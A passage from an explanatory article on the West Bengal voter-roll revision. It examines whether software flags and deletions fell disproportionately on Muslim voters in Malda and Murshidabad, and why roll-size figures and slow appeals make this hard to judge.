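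The flags had been concentrated in some of the same communities. The Reporters' Collective found high concentrations of logical discrepancies in Malda and Murshidabad, two Muslim-majority districts on the Bangladesh border, although both had started with low shares of unmapped voters. People there had generally been able to find a relative on the 2002 roll, but the software then flagged many of those links.

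A lawyer for the Trinamool Congress told the Supreme Court that the deletions targeted one community. None of the rules mentions religion, but they could have this effect without anyone intending it. Abbreviations such as Md and Sk are common in Muslim names, and Muslim families in the older generations were somewhat larger on average. The Commission's supporters could argue instead that migrants from Bangladesh who had registered illegally would also be mostly Muslim. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many people from each community the software flagged, how many the judges removed, and how many won their appeals.

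Changes in the size of the roll are a poor substitute, because the roll of February 28, 2026 seems to have left out the 6 million people whose cases were still before the judges, and more than half of them later got back on. Chatterjee reports that between 2024 and that date, the number of women on the roll fell by 15.4 percent and the number of men by 15.0 percent, and that the roll shrank by 32 percent in both Malda and Kolkata South. The number of voters registered as third gender fell from 1,773 to 1,150, or 35 percent.

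Appeals would be better evidence, but the tribunals have made the least progress in the districts where the question matters most, Malda and Murshidabad. These two districts account for about 1.28 million appeals, a third of the state's total, and the tribunals had decided 1,958 of them by August 7.
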